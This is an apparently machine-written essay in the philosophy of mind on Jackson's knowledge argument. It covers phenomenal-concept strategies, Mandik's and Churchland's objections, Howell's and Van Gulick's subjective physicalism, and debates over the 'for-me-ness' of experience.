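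Chalmers supports the first premise with Mary's zombie twin. When she leaves her room, she becomes able to sort red things together, and she may think, "I am in this state now." But Chalmers sees no reason to suppose she makes a discovery like Mary's, since there is nothing it is like for her to see a tomato. He also imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond how they function. He thinks the one who says no would be right in their world, although the one who says yes would be right in ours.

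Accounts like Balog's illustrate the dilemma. Suppose an engineer builds a system that embeds one of its own neural states, N, in a representation of the form "that state: N". The system could keep track of N, but if the engineer replaced N with a different state that did the same job, nothing in the system's knowledge would seem to change. This doesn't look like Mary's knowledge of red. If the embedded state is instead an experience from the start, the system might know what the experience is like, but the engineer hasn't explained how a physical system comes to have that knowledge. Chalmers calls an account of phenomenal concepts "thin" if it is physically explicable but too weak to explain what Mary learns, and "thick" if it is strong enough to explain that but not physically explicable.

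Balog accepts both halves of this argument but denies that it counts against physicalism. She points out that we can state C in physical terms, in which case the physical facts explain it, or in phenomenal terms, in which case it explains our epistemic situation. On her view these are two descriptions of one fact. The new gap between the descriptions is another instance of the old gap between brains and experiences, and the nature of phenomenal concepts explains both. Anyone who insists that the new gap must be a gap in reality is assuming the principle that the strategy was meant to undermine.

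Balog is right that the dilemma doesn't refute physicalism. Chalmers agrees, and even thinks that accepting a gap between physical processes and phenomenal concepts is a type-B physicalist's most reasonable response. But Balog also claims to give a clear physical explanation of why there is a gap, and this is harder to accept. Her explanation goes from the brain to Mary's discovery, but halfway through it switches from the physical description of C to the phenomenal one, and nothing in the physical description explains why the phenomenal one should apply. This switch will seem harmless to anyone who already accepts that the two describe the same fact, but it gives doubters no new reason to accept that. Balog calls the result a stalemate, and thinks that only the overall simplicity and explanatory power of the two world views could break it.

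Another reply is that zombies would share our epistemic situation. They would lack experiences but have other inner states, and their beliefs about those states would be as true and well justified as our beliefs about our experiences. Chalmers reads Papineau as holding something like this about a silicon zombie. Many physicalists think that what a belief is about depends on its causes, and that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. On these views, a zombie could have beliefs about its inner states, and those beliefs could count as knowledge. Chalmers objects that people who conceive of zombies imagine beings with much poorer inner lives than ours, and that relying on these theories of belief and knowledge begs the question. His objection has some force, but his own claim that Zombie Mary learns nothing comparable rests on an intuition about consciousness that such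 physicalists don't share.

Murillo-Lara questions the use of zombies altogether. If a creature must have all our psychological attributes to share our epistemic situation, then zombies fail to share it simply because they lack a kind of mental state that we have. Their failure would not show that the concepts are inadequate to explain what Mary knows. This is a good point against anyone who expected the concepts to explain her knowledge on their own. It is less helpful to physicalists who hoped to explain her knowledge physically, because the missing mental state is the experience itself, which they would still have to explain.

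Physicalists can also try to explain only why Mary can't infer phenomenal truths from physical ones. Nagel suggested that people imagine experiences and brain states by different means, and Christopher Hill developed this into the view that phenomenal and physical concepts have separate roles in thought. Even a zombie's brain could keep two such sets of beliefs apart. Chalmers grants that this separation might explain physically why nobody can infer one set from the other, but replies that it doesn't explain the knowledge Mary gains. Still, the more limited explanation matters for the original argument. If physical creatures like us would be unable to make the inference whether or not they were conscious, then Mary's inability to make it is weak evidence that experience is non-physical.

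### Denying that experience is required

All these accounts except the ability hypothesis try to explain how Mary learns some truth by seeing red. Mandik later came to suspect that there was nothing to explain, because people could know what an experience is like without having had it or anything like it. In *The Neurophilosophy of Subjectivity*, he takes the opposing claim to be that, for at least one type of experience, nobody can know what it is like without having had a relevantly similar experience. The claim can't cover every experience, since few people think Mary would be surprised by her first 17-sided polygon. Mandik regards it as a bold empirical claim about how brains acquire concepts, and thinks the evidence weighs more against it than for it.

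Some simple models of the brain support the claim. Paul Churchland treats concepts as patterns in an artificial neural network, in which signals travel only forwards from input to output. Such a network learns to tell dogs from cats by gradually adjusting the strengths of its connections as it is shown pictures of each. If brains worked this way, Mary would need exposure to red to acquire the concept of it. But Mandik points out that these networks can't account for inference, as when someone thinks of mammals because they were thinking about dogs. Better models include signals that travel sideways and backwards. Antonio and Hanna Damasio proposed "convergence zones", groups of neurons that receive signals from several brain regions and send signals back to them. Mandik asks why such signals couldn't set up the connections that Mary's concept of red requires, without her seeing anything red.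 In Dennett's more fanciful version, a bolt of lightning rearranges the brain of "Swamp Mary" into the state it would have reached after she saw a rose.

Perhaps this could happen, but it wouldn't refute Jackson, whose argument requires only that Mary can't reason from the physical facts to what red is like. Being struck by lightning isn't reasoning, and if Mary used her neuroscience to rewire herself, she would still acquire something her textbooks hadn't given her. It is also unclear whether the rewired Mary would know what red is like or only have a true belief about it. Mandik sets aside what would justify her belief.

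Mandik also withdraws much of his support for his earlier account. Someone who has matched the two halves of the Jell-O box can put one in a pocket with a coin and a lip balm, travel far away and still identify it by touch. Other people can refer to it as the largest thing in Mandik's pocket last Wednesday. Similarly, even if only Jones's senses could detect some property, Smith could refer to it as "the property that only Jones's senses detect". This is a problem for the claim that only one kind of state can represent the property. But it does not show that Smith understands what Jones's experience is like. Ben can refer to "the taste Ana is having now" without knowing what that taste is like. Mandik anticipates the complaint that using such descriptions is cheating, and asks why a long enough description couldn't represent everything that an experience does. The question is fair, but he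 doesn't produce such a description.

Churchland comes closer to doing so. He identifies colour sensations with patterns of activity across three kinds of cell, so that a certain pink might be a "chord" of 95, 80 and 80 hertz. Musicians who study harmony learn to hear the notes in a chord, and he thinks people who learned the neuroscience could introspect the components of their sensations in the same way. His theory also predicts strange afterimages, which appear when certain cells tire and recover at different rates. They include a yellow as dark as black and a "hyperbolic orange" more intense than the orange of any ordinary object.

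Mandik uses these colours in a thought experiment. Larry and Hyperbolic Mary have both seen all the usual colours, and neither has had one of the strange afterimages. Only Hyperbolic Mary knows the theory that predicts them. When they see hyperbolic orange for the first time, Larry will be more surprised than she is. Jackson's supporters treat the original Mary's surprise at seeing red as a sign that she didn't know what it was like. Mandik concludes by the same standard that Hyperbolic Mary must have known more than Larry about what her new experience would be like.

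She probably did know more, since she could have told Larry that the orange would be more intense than any he had seen. But people can be surprised because they did not expect an experience at all, as well as because they did not know what it would be like. A patient whose dentist has described a sensation in advance may be less startled by it and still learn how it feels. More importantly, Hyperbolic Mary has already seen ordinary orange, which is a relevantly similar experience, so the case is compatible with the claim Mandik wants to reject. He concedes that the case does not show that all knowledge of what experiences are like can be had before the experiences themselves.

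His final argument is more modest and more convincing. Larry could not have discovered by introspection that hyperbolic orange was possible, so we should be wary of relying on introspection to conclude that nobody could know what red is like before seeing it. This gives us reason to be less confident about Mary, but not to think that she would already know.

Even if Mandik is right, epistemic subjectivity could survive, since it requires only that the knower be able to have the experience. Swamp Mary and Hyperbolic Mary both have that ability, because their colour vision is normal. To show that epistemic subjectivity is an illusion, Mandik would need a case in which someone like Knut Nordby, who could never see colours, comes to understand fully what red is like. Churchland's chord analogy is the only part of Mandik's argument that might show this, but the musicians in it can already hear.

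## The view that some physical facts can be fully grasped only by having the experience

Physicalists can also accept epistemic subjectivity in full. According to Robert Howell's subjective physicalism, everything is physical, but people can fully grasp some physical states only by being in them. If seeing red is one of these states, Mary's lectures were about seeing red, but no further lecture would have let her fully understand it. Van Gulick defends a similar view, though he speaks of facts where Howell speaks of theories. He thinks there were physical facts that Mary could not have known.

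### Mary and objective theories

Howell (2007), in *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity*, changes the Mary argument in two ways. He supposes that Mary has all the objective information about the world, meaning everything that screens and lectures can convey, whether or not it is physical. Since she still gains understanding on her release, he concludes that objective information is not enough for a complete understanding of the world. He is therefore arguing against objectivism, the view that an objective theory of the world could be complete.

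*The Ontology of Subjective Physicalism* (Howell 2009) gives a necessary condition for a theory to be objective. The theory cannot require people to enter, or even be able to enter, a fully specific type of state, such as tasting exactly this coffee, in order to fully understand states of that type. If the condition were not restricted to fully specific types, the science of wakefulness would count as subjective, because people must be awake to understand it. With the restriction it does not, because understanding it requires no particular degree of wakefulness. If facts about an experience are epistemically subjective, no theory that meets Howell's condition can give a full understanding of them.

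Howell sets aside another sense of "subjective", in which a theory is subjective because it concerns things that could not exist without subjects. This sense is close to experiential subjectivity. If we used it, no objective theory could cover a world with people in it, so objectivism would be false by definition.

Howell also intends the condition to concern what is logically necessary for understanding, so practical obstacles are irrelevant. Suppose only one kind of microscope can detect a certain particle. The theory of that particle would still be objective, because an engineer could make the microscope beep instead of displaying an image, and other detectors are at least conceivable. But he thinks there is no conceivable way to fully understand seeing red without having the experience.

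Howell supports this view with a thought experiment. Some musicians hear a piece in their heads when they read the score, and he imagines people who similarly enter a brain state when they read a neuroscientific description of it. If Mary were one of them, she could learn what red is like from her black-and-white screen. But objectivism would still be false, because she would understand the experience only by undergoing it. The same would be true if she used her neuroscience to rewire her brain.

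Howell argues that every physicalist who lets Mary learn something has to accept this conclusion. Simply being in a state does not teach a person anything. For example, someone who has read what a salt pill does to the blood may learn nothing by swallowing one. So a physicalist who says that Mary gains a phenomenal concept has to explain why using it teaches her something. If she already knew everything about such concepts, it is unclear what she could learn by using one. If she did not, there was something about them, or about the experiences they refer to, that she could understand only from the inside. Howell uses the term "acquaintance" for knowing a state by being in it. Balog could accept most of this, since her theory is partly meant to explain acquaintance. But Howell thinks experiences are already puzzling before anyone forms concepts of them, so phenomenal concepts cannot provide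 the main explanation.

### Churchland's ectoplasm

Howell changed the argument's target largely because of Paul Churchland's objection that it would work equally well against dualism. In *The Direct Introspection of Brain States*, Churchland supposes that all mental phenomena depend on a non-physical substance, ectoplasm, and makes Mary an "ectoplasmologist" who knows all about its hidden structure and the laws it obeys. She still doesn't know what it is like to see red. Churchland concludes that the argument confuses two kinds of knowledge. In her room Mary mastered a set of true sentences, but she lacked a representation of redness in whatever medium the brain uses for sensations. He thinks the difference may lie in "the manner of the knowing, not in the nature of the thing(s) known".

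Jackson replied that black-and-white lectures could not convey the full dualist account. Nagasawa, in *The Knowledge Argument Against Dualism*, shows that this reply works for one kind of dualist but not for another. He imagines a future science of some mental stuff, X, that explains thoughts and feelings in the way physics explains the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules. A scientist could master this theory without ever seeing a colour, so dualists who hope for such an explanation are as vulnerable to the knowledge argument as physicalists are. This is true whether X is a substance or a property. The argument does not threaten dualists who think that experiences are basic and cannot be explained by anything more fundamental.

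Howell accepts Churchland's point and explains why positing more things would not have helped. Mary's problem is that she has only a list of everything in the world, and adding "the redness of red" to it would give her the name of something she still didn't understand. But dualists can say this too, provided they don't present dualism as another objective theory. Howell concedes that the Mary argument gives no reason to prefer subjective physicalism to "subjective dualism", so he needs a different argument for physicalism.

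### Keeping physicalism as a claim about what exists

If the physical has to be objective, as Nagel held, "subjective physicalism" is a contradiction. Howell therefore defines physicalism without mentioning knowledge or understanding. On Howell's definition, physicalism is true if every possible world that duplicates ours physically either duplicates it in all respects or contains such a duplicate as a part. The second option allows for a world just like ours but with ghosts added, since the possibility of such a world shouldn't make physicalism false in ours. The possibility of a zombie world would make physicalism false, because that world would match ours physically without containing a duplicate of Ana's taste of coffee.

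In 2009 Howell counted something as physical, for this definition, if it is fundamental, might not have existed, and is neither an experience nor a representation of anything. He later proposed a positive test. According to Brown's review of his 2013 book *Consciousness and the Limits of Objectivity*, a basic property is physical if there is nothing more to it than its implications for how things are distributed in space and time.

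Critics doubt that a definition of this sort captures physicalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* mentions the argument that matter could necessitate experience even if experience were something new that emerges from it. The same article describes Sam Coleman's proposal for keeping a link between the physical and the objective. Coleman distinguishes what any creature with suitable senses and intelligence could understand from what a creature could understand without having any specific experience, and he thinks physicalists need only the first kind of objectivity. On that view, redness could be physical because anyone with the right eyes and brain can come to understand it, even if they have to see red first.

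Howell's view comes in two versions. According to exclusive subjective physicalism, even a completed physics would leave out some physical properties, which people can grasp only through experience. According to the inclusive version, a completed physics would cover every property but would not give a full grasp of all of them. On the exclusive version, Ben's neuroscience books never mention the taste of coffee, whereas on the inclusive version they describe it without conveying what it is like. Howell's 2009 paper defends the inclusive version.

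### The dualist's dilemma

Dualists can ask Howell whether Mary grasps a new property when she sees the tomato. If she does, they argue, physics left out a property and property dualism is true. If she doesn't, she had already grasped everything there was to grasp from physical descriptions. Howell points out that an exclusive subjective physicalist could say the property is new to her but still physical. But he has chosen the inclusive version, so he needs another answer.

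An older argument strengthens the dilemma. J. J. C. Smart reported it in 1959 while defending the view that sensations are brain processes, and philosophers usually credit it to Max Black. People once took the Morning Star and the Evening Star for two heavenly bodies, although both are Venus, because they knew the planet through two properties, its appearance in the morning sky and its appearance in the evening sky. Now suppose that a yellow flash in someone's visual experience is a brain process. People know about this single event in two ways, so it too seems to need two properties, and one of them, being a yellow flash, does not seem physical. The physicalist is therefore left with a mental property even after identifying the mental event with a brain process.

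Identifying the two properties with each other doesn't seem to help. According to the argument, if a single property looks like two, it must have two further properties through which people know it, so each identification leaves the physicalist with more properties than before. Loar tries to avoid this by denying that phenomenal concepts pick out experiences through any further property. Howell responds more generally, pointing out that the argument would cause trouble for every attempt to identify one property with another, including attempts that have nothing to do with the mind. He therefore suspects that it makes a mistaken assumption about properties.

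### Properties and the way we think about them

The assumption, which Howell calls intensionalism, is that differences between properties follow differences between concepts. More precisely, properties F and G are distinct if and only if nobody could discover by reflection alone that the concepts of F and G necessarily apply to the same things. Being a bachelor and being an unmarried man would then be one property, while being in pain and being in a certain brain state would be two. Howell's alternative is extensionalism, the view that a property's identity does not depend on how anyone thinks about it. Some extensionalists identify properties by the causal powers they give to whatever has them. If extensionalism is true, Mary can know a single property in two ways.

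Howell finds intensionalism extravagant and thinks it makes features of the world depend too much on our minds, but his main argument against it is about causation. Whether one thing causes another does not depend on how we think about them, so properties that are independent of our thinking should be enough to account for everything that happens. Any extra properties that intensionalism adds would then cause nothing. Dualists often face this problem with qualia, and Howell takes it as a sign that their concepts have led them to believe in properties that don't exist.

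Howell gives a parallel reply to the zombie argument, which in his view assumes that every world we can consistently conceive of is possible. It seems conceivable that this principle is false, so by its own standard it could be false. But a principle of this kind is necessarily true if it is true at all, so if it could be false, it is false. Its defenders can answer that only the conceptions of an ideal reasoner count. Howell asks what makes a reasoner ideal. If ideal reasoners are by definition never wrong about what is possible, nobody can show that zombies are ideally conceivable without already knowing that they are possible. If ideal reasoning is something more definite, such as flawless deduction, it isn't clear why it should be an infallible guide to possibility. He concludes that conceivability is good but fallible evidence of possibility.

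Both replies work against a dualist who relies on a general principle about concepts. A more cautious dualist could agree with Howell about water and temperature, and claim only that experience is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes such an argument to Philip Goff. If the concept Mary acquires reveals the nature of red experience, and pure physicalism is true, then she already knew that whole nature and had nothing left to learn about it. In *Review of Consciousness and the limits of objectivity*, McClelland (2013) similarly worries that Mary might learn something about redness that rules out its being physical. Howell has to say that her experience gives her a fuller grasp of a physical property without showing her that it is physical, but his case for extensionalism doesn't explain how an experience could do this.

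### Aspects and their price

On Howell's account, Mary comes to grasp an aspect of a property she already knew about. He compares aspects to the halves of an atom. Some ancient philosophers believed that atoms have no parts. Anything that takes up space has a front half and a back half, but they held that nothing could separate an atom's halves, even though the mind can tell them apart. Howell thinks the feel of seeing red is related to its physical side in the same way. Neither could exist without the other, so zombies are impossible. Nagel's recent speculation about thirst is similar, except that Nagel hopes for a new concept that would make the connection intelligible, and Howell does not expect one.

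A dualist might object that, on this view, Mary's discovery is as trivial as hearing facts she already knew repeated in Russian. Howell replies that some ways of knowing matter more than others. We first know our experiences by having them, and this way of knowing is closely tied to our idea of ourselves as thinking beings.

The comparison with atoms helps less than it seems to, because anyone who knows the size and shape of an atom can work out that it has two halves, whereas Mary could not work out the feel of red from everything she knew about the brain. Howell accepts that some readers will insist that aspects are properties under another name. He says that they should prefer the exclusive version, and that little would then separate the two versions. He may also have to deny that two different properties can necessarily go together and say, for instance, that having equal sides and having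 equal angles are aspects of one property of triangles.

Brown thinks aspects come close to non-physical qualia. He also wonders whether basic properties with aspects could still pass Howell's later test for being physical, since their implications for space and time would leave the aspects out. He would prefer to say that once Mary has the concept of red experience, she can deduce the rest from physics. Nobody expects her to deduce that water is H2O without the concept of water, and he doesn't see why experience should be held to a higher standard. This would rescue objectivism if she could acquire the concept without having the experience, but Howell's condition still fails if she has to see red first.

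Howell admits that he can't explain why some physical states have subjective aspects and others do not. He thinks we shouldn't expect an objective explanation of everything about experience, any more than we expect to analyse a poem using only mathematics. Although this reasonably excuses neuroscientists who cannot convey what red is like, it doesn't do much to excuse being unable to say why brains have experiences and livers presumably do not, because that explanation need not convey what any experience is like. McClelland makes the related point that Howell leaves acquaintance unexplained, and the mystery of consciousness might simply be how matter without feeling can give rise to it.

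Howell prefers this view to dualism mainly because it gives experience a causal role. Dualists have to admit that the physical property could have existed without the feel, and it seems that everything would then have happened just as before. On Howell's view, removing the feel would remove the physical property too. But even if the two can't be separated, it doesn't follow that the feel causes anything. McClelland adds that the argument against non-physical causes is far from conclusive. He and Brown both complain that Howell neglects Russellian monism, which also gives experience a causal role. On some versions of Russellian monism, experience, or something closely related to it, is the inner nature of the things whose behaviour physics describes. Howell could appeal to simplicity instead, but according to *Acquaintance, parsimony, and epiphenomenalism* (2019), physicalists who accept acquaintance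 face special obstacles in doing so. Howell's view is coherent but has only a small advantage over its rivals.

### Van Gulick's three steps

Van Gulick, unlike Howell, tries to use a theory of the mind to derive the limit on what outsiders can grasp, and he argues that physicalists of his kind should expect such a limit.

Van Gulick begins by defining physical facts broadly enough to include facts outside physics. On his definition, a fact is physical if physics fully specifies it or if other physical facts fully realise it. Applying the second clause repeatedly brings in chemical facts, then biological, psychological and social facts. Since the definition places no condition on who can understand a fact, it allows for physical facts that only some creatures can understand.

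The second step concerns what understanding requires. Van Gulick compares mental representations to tools, and thinks that their content, or what they represent, depends on how they help a creature tell things apart and deal with them successfully. Many of these jobs exist only within a larger system. A bat's representation of an echo, for instance, helps it catch a moth in the dark, and nothing in a human brain does that. Creatures without the right organisation and practical abilities cannot have representations with the same content, which limits the facts they can understand.

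In the third step he applies this to the way minds represent themselves. He argues that conscious minds are self-understanding, in that they are always in some way aware of their own conscious thoughts. They are also "autopoietic", meaning that they create, maintain and control themselves, partly by representing themselves. These representations get their content from their roles in this process, and a mind organised differently could not have representations with those roles. Van Gulick concludes that someone can understand the facts in question only by instantiating them, that is, by having a mind of which they are true. The facts are still physical, because the brain realises them.

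If this is right, some physical facts about seeing red are subjective, so nobody who has never seen red could know all the physical facts, and Jackson's story contradicts itself. According to the blog post *Subjective Physicalism*, Torin Alter also points out that physicalism doesn't imply that lectures can teach every physical fact. Mandik's earlier account had the same result, but it relied on an elusive property that Van Gulick's account doesn't use.

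### Facts or ways of representing them

Howell finds talk of subjective facts "grating and oxymoronic", and prefers to call theories subjective. The difference is substantive, because even if we accept Van Gulick's first two steps, they show only that outsiders lack certain representations. Just as two different tools can often work on the same object, Ben might lack Ana's way of representing the taste of coffee and still represent the same taste in another way.

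To get from representations to facts, Van Gulick needs a further premise about how to count facts. If we count them as finely as contents, it is one fact that a glass contains water and another that it contains H2O, and Mary did lack some facts in her room. But physicalists who think she learns an old fact in a new way could agree, since they would only be counting facts differently. If we count more coarsely, so that these are one fact, Mary may have known every fact about seeing red, though one way of representing some of them was unavailable to her.

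The third step may not supply what is missing. If a mind partly creates itself by representing itself, its representations help make the fact what it is, rather than just giving access to it. But outsiders may still be able to understand such a fact. A club exists partly because its members think of themselves as a club, and a historian can understand that without joining. Perhaps the historian doesn't know what it was like to be a member, but then the limit comes from something special about experience, not from the general point that some things exist by representing themselves.

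Van Gulick's functionalism makes the problem worse. If a representation's functional role fixes its content, Mary should be able to learn about the content by learning about the role. Jackson counts functional roles among the things she learned in her room, and Howell agrees that people can understand a functional description without being in the state it describes. Van Gulick could answer that full understanding requires having a representation that plays the role, not just a description of the role. He may be right, but this answer is very close to Howell's claim about acquaintance, and the three steps don't establish it.

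The argument also fits bats better than it fits Mary. Bats' minds plausibly have a different organisation from ours, but Mary has an ordinary human brain and normal colour vision. To include her, Van Gulick has to add that a representation of seeing red can acquire its role only when someone sees red. This may be how people normally develop, but a Mary whose brain had been rewired would be a counterexample. He also needs to say how similar two minds have to be for such understanding, because if content depends on the organisation of a whole mind, small differences between Ana and Clara might prevent Clara from fully understanding Ana's experience.

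Van Gulick shows that a subjective fact can be physical. But he goes too far in claiming that subjective facts confirm physicalism because his version of it predicts them. Dualists also expect that outsiders can't fully understand an experience, so the prediction doesn't favour physicalism over dualism. Moreover, his definition counts facts about the taste of coffee as physical only if physical facts fully realise them, which dualists deny.

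## The view that every experience is given to a subject

If Howell or Van Gulick is right, physicalists can accept that Ben won't fully understand the taste of coffee until he tries some. But they still have to account for the fact that the taste exists for Ana, and it isn't obvious what that means. The tasting may be Ana's only in the way that her liver is hers. Or the fact that it exists for her may be part of what the experience is like, so that a full description would have to mention this as well as the bitterness. Philosophers who hold the second view call this feature for-me-ness, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

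### How its defenders describe it

Howell and Thompson quote several standard descriptions of experience as given to a subject. Levine points out that there is something it is like for him to see his red diskette case, but nothing it is like for the case to be red. Uriah Kriegel draws a related distinction within phenomenal character. When he looks at the blue sky, he distinguishes a bluish component of his experience from a "for-me" component. The bluishness makes it the particular experience it is, and the for-me-ness makes it an experience at all.

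Dan Zahavi, who works in the tradition of Edmund Husserl and Jean-Paul Sartre, speaks of experience as given to someone, meaning that it is present to the person living through it. In *For-Me-Ness*, he and Kriegel hold that for-me-ness belongs to how people experience things, not to what they experience. They do not think of it as the extra ingredient that the word "component" might suggest. It is not a quality like the taste of lemon or the smell of crushed mint, and no experience could consist of it alone. We notice for-me-ness by attending to what stays the same from one experience to the next, whereas we notice tastes and smells by attending to what changes. Zahavi and Kriegel think every experience has it, including the experiences of animals that cannot think about themselves. Coseru (2024), in *Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One*, defends a similar view even for drug-induced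 ego dissolution.

Strawson's subject thesis is simpler, since it makes no claim about phenomenal character. It also doesn't require a self that lasts. *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood* (Zahavi 2018) reports that Strawson thinks each experience has its own subject, so that a human being has a great many short-lived selves over a lifetime. Someone could therefore accept the thesis while doubting that anything in Ana persists from one cup to the next.

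### Several claims under one name

Marie Guillot complains that philosophers use "for-me-ness", "me-ness" and "mineness" interchangeably. She distinguishes them, and Zahavi sets out her distinction before replying to it. For-me-ness is the special awareness Ana has of her tasting while it is going on. Me-ness is Ana's awareness of herself as she tastes. Mineness is her awareness of the tasting as her own, which involves the tasting, herself and the relation between them. Having one of these kinds of awareness doesn't obviously require having the others, just as seeing a cup doesn't require seeing one's own eyes.

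Guillot thinks ordinary experience has all three features: for-me-ness, me-ness and mineness. Zahavi had used "mineness" and "for-me-ness" as synonyms, and critics took him to be defending something stronger than Guillot does. He replies that, as she defines the terms, he claims less than she does, because he thinks me-ness and mineness appear only when people reflect. When he runs to catch a bus, he says, his attention is on the bus, and he isn't aware of his experiences as belonging to him.

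Nida-Rümelin draws different distinctions in *Basic Intentionality, Primitive Awareness, and Awareness of Oneself*. She begins with basic intentionality, the fact that in every experience something appears to a subject. What appears need not exist. When someone closes their eyes and seems to see red points flying around, points appear to a subject although there are no points. Nida-Rümelin considers basic intentionality a fact about the structure of experience, not about what experience is like.

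Nida-Rümelin then distinguishes two kinds of awareness. Primitive awareness is the awareness people have of an experience simply by having it. On her account, Ana is primitively aware of tasting coffee if and only if the tasting is part of what it is like to be Ana then. Ana's weight is also one of her properties, but having it isn't part of what it is like to be her. The other kind is awareness of basic intentionality. Nida-Rümelin believes that in every experience the subject is aware, without using concepts, that something is appearing to her, and so is aware of herself as the one to whom it appears.

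Putting the two classifications together gives at least five claims about Ana and her coffee:

1. The tasting has a subject, namely Ana.
2. The tasting is part of what it is like to be Ana at that moment.
3. The tasting shares with all Ana's other experiences some further feature that is part of what they are like.
4. In tasting the coffee, Ana is aware of herself.
5. In tasting the coffee, Ana is aware of the tasting as hers.

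The claim that the tasting has a subject is close to trivial, since it is hard to make sense of a taste that nobody tastes, but there is no trivial answer to what sort of thing a subject is. The claim that the tasting is part of what it is like to be Ana is also trivial, because nobody who thinks she has the experience could deny it. Nida-Rümelin acknowledges that attributing primitive awareness to someone adds nothing to saying that they have the experience. The other three claims are substantial, since a philosopher could reject all of them and still believe in experiences and in subjects who have them.

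### Howell and Thompson's two conditions

Howell and Thompson propose a test to distinguish the trivial claims from the substantial ones. Genuine for-me-ness, which they call "phenomenal me-ness", has to meet two conditions. First, it must contribute to the phenomenal character of experience, not merely be necessary for experience. If Planck's constant had been very different, nobody would have had any experiences, but no part of what coffee tastes like corresponds to Planck's constant. Second, it must in some way present or refer to the self. If a faint hum accompanied everything Ana ever experienced, it would meet the first condition, but something more would have to make it a sense of herself and not, for example, a sense of the present moment.

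Several familiar facts fail the test. One is that Ana's tasting is hers. The activity in her liver is also hers, and ownership alone adds nothing to what either is like. Another is that Ana is conscious of being conscious. In one sense this is true whenever she is conscious, just as anyone who yells is yelling a yell, but it doesn't follow that there is a second yell or a second consciousness.

Howell and Thompson also ask whether for-me-ness would be the same in everyone. If it were not, Ana's experiences would have a character that nobody else's could have. They find this implausible, partly because an exact physical duplicate of Ana would then have different experiences from hers. If for-me-ness exists, it is much more likely to be a generic feature that Ana's and Clara's experiences both have.

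The second condition is harder for Zahavi's view to meet than the first, because he denies that the self is among the things we experience. Howell and Thompson allow that the self might appear in some special way, not as an object. But if it doesn't appear at all, it is hard to see why the feature should be called for-*me*-ness. So the condition seems a fair test of whether a feature deserves that name, even if a feature that fails it could still be interesting.

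### The apple and the lemon

In his best-known argument, from *Subjectivity and Selfhood* (2005), Zahavi asks readers to imagine seeing a green apple, then seeing a yellow lemon, and then remembering the lemon. The first and last experiences have different objects, and one is a perception while the other is a memory. But Zahavi thinks they clearly do not differ as radically as one person's experience differs from another's, and he concludes that both have the same first-personal character.

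Howell and Thompson agree that the two experiences have something in common, since both are experiences and both have the same subject. But it doesn't follow that they share any phenomenal character, just as two letters by the same author need not share any words.

Zahavi's comparison with another person raises a further problem. If for-me-ness is generic, Clara's experience of an apple has it too, so it can't be what makes Ana's two experiences closer to each other than either is to Clara's. It could do that only if it had a character specific to Ana, and Zahavi doesn't claim that there is such a character. The obvious explanation is that the two experiences are both Ana's, which is true on any view.

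In his reply, Zahavi gives a different example, comparing his own feeling of joy with his awareness of someone else's joy, which he gathers from their face and what they say. He argues that these differ as experiences and not merely in who knows what. He is right, but the difference may be entirely qualitative, since one experience contains joy and the other contains the sight of a smile. To show that for-me-ness makes a difference of its own, he would need two experiences that differed only in whether they had it, but on his view every experience has it.

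### Grünbaum's argument from first-person thought

Thor Grünbaum argues from the way people think about themselves. Suppose Ana notices in the café mirror that a customer's sleeve is trailing in a cup. She doesn't move her arm until she thinks, "That's my sleeve." Thoughts of this kind are special in three ways. They cannot fail to refer to the person thinking them, the thinker is certain that they refer to her, and they connect what she knows about the world directly with her motives for acting. Howell and Thompson state the argument roughly as follows:

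1. Conscious experience is part of what explains these features of first-person thought.
2. It could not help to explain them if experiences lacked for-me-ness, because they would then be anonymous.
3. So experiences have for-me-ness.

The first premise is disputable, because John Perry, Gareth Evans and many others have developed theories of first-person thought that give conscious experience no central role. Howell and Thompson nevertheless grant it, because they find it odd that our most basic self-consciousness would have nothing to do with consciousness. They object to the second premise, which relies on an ambiguity in the word "anonymous". The word could mean that nothing in an experience's phenomenal character refers to its owner, or that the experience leaves open who its owner is. The first doesn't imply the second. Ana's tasting may put her in a position to think "I am tasting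 coffee" simply because it is hers.

A sign of ownership within the experience wouldn't help anyway. If each of Ana's experiences came with a label reading "mine", she could still wonder whether the label was correct, and Clara's experiences would have the same label. Grünbaum admits that a person can come to feel alienated from anything their experience contains. Howell and Thompson suspect that he has in mind a "me-ish" way of being aware of things, and they have some sympathy for that idea. But if so, his argument supports the view that experience can underlie first-person thought without presenting the self, rather than the view that experience presents it.

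### Hume's search and the transparency of experience

David Hume reported in the eighteenth century that whenever he looked for himself, he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. Jesse Prinz has updated Hume's point, concluding that experience contains no "I" quality, whether a special one or one made up of ordinary perceptions, sensations and emotions. He accepts that people's interests and histories affect what they experience, and denies only that anyone experiences being the owner of an experience.

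Zahavi and Kriegel reply that Hume's observation is compatible with their view, and that Prinz has missed a fourth possibility, a constant feature of how everything appears. The reply is fair, but it makes for-me-ness very hard to identify. Ana can pick out bitterness by comparing coffee with milk, but if every experience has for-me-ness, she can't compare an experience that has it with one that lacks it.

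Nida-Rümelin accepts this consequence for the kind of self-awareness she believes in. She thinks people can discover it only by setting aside everything that distinguishes one experience from another. She also suggests that if we were aware of the structure of experience all along, this would explain why we agree so readily that every experience has a subject. But we could also agree because of what we mean by "experience", just as we agree that every debt has a creditor because of what we mean by "debt". Nida-Rümelin relies mainly on reflection about what it is like to experience anything, however, rather than on our readiness to agree. Readers who reflect and find no awareness of themselves will not be persuaded.

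A related objection appeals to the transparency of experience. When people try to attend to an experience, they seem to find only what it presents. In Gilbert Harman's example, Eloise looks at a tree and experiences the colours as features of the tree and its surroundings, never as features of her experience. Howell and Thompson think some philosophers conclude too much from such cases. They accept only that when we are not reflecting, we are not directly aware of our experiences as experiences. Sartre went a little further, holding that the "me" disappeared when he was absorbed in the world. If that is right, neither me-ness nor mineness is present in every experience.

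For-me-ness in Zahavi's sense is harder to argue against. Zahavi and Kriegel compare a person who consciously sees a yellow lemon with a patient with blindsight, whose brain registers things that the patient has no experience of seeing. Both may represent the same colour and shape, but only the person who consciously sees the lemon has it presented to them. Fred Dretske took transparency so far as to say that everything you are aware of would be the same if you were a zombie. He accepted that you therefore have no direct way of knowing that you aren't one, which Zahavi and Kriegel reasonably treat as a reason to reject his version of transparency.

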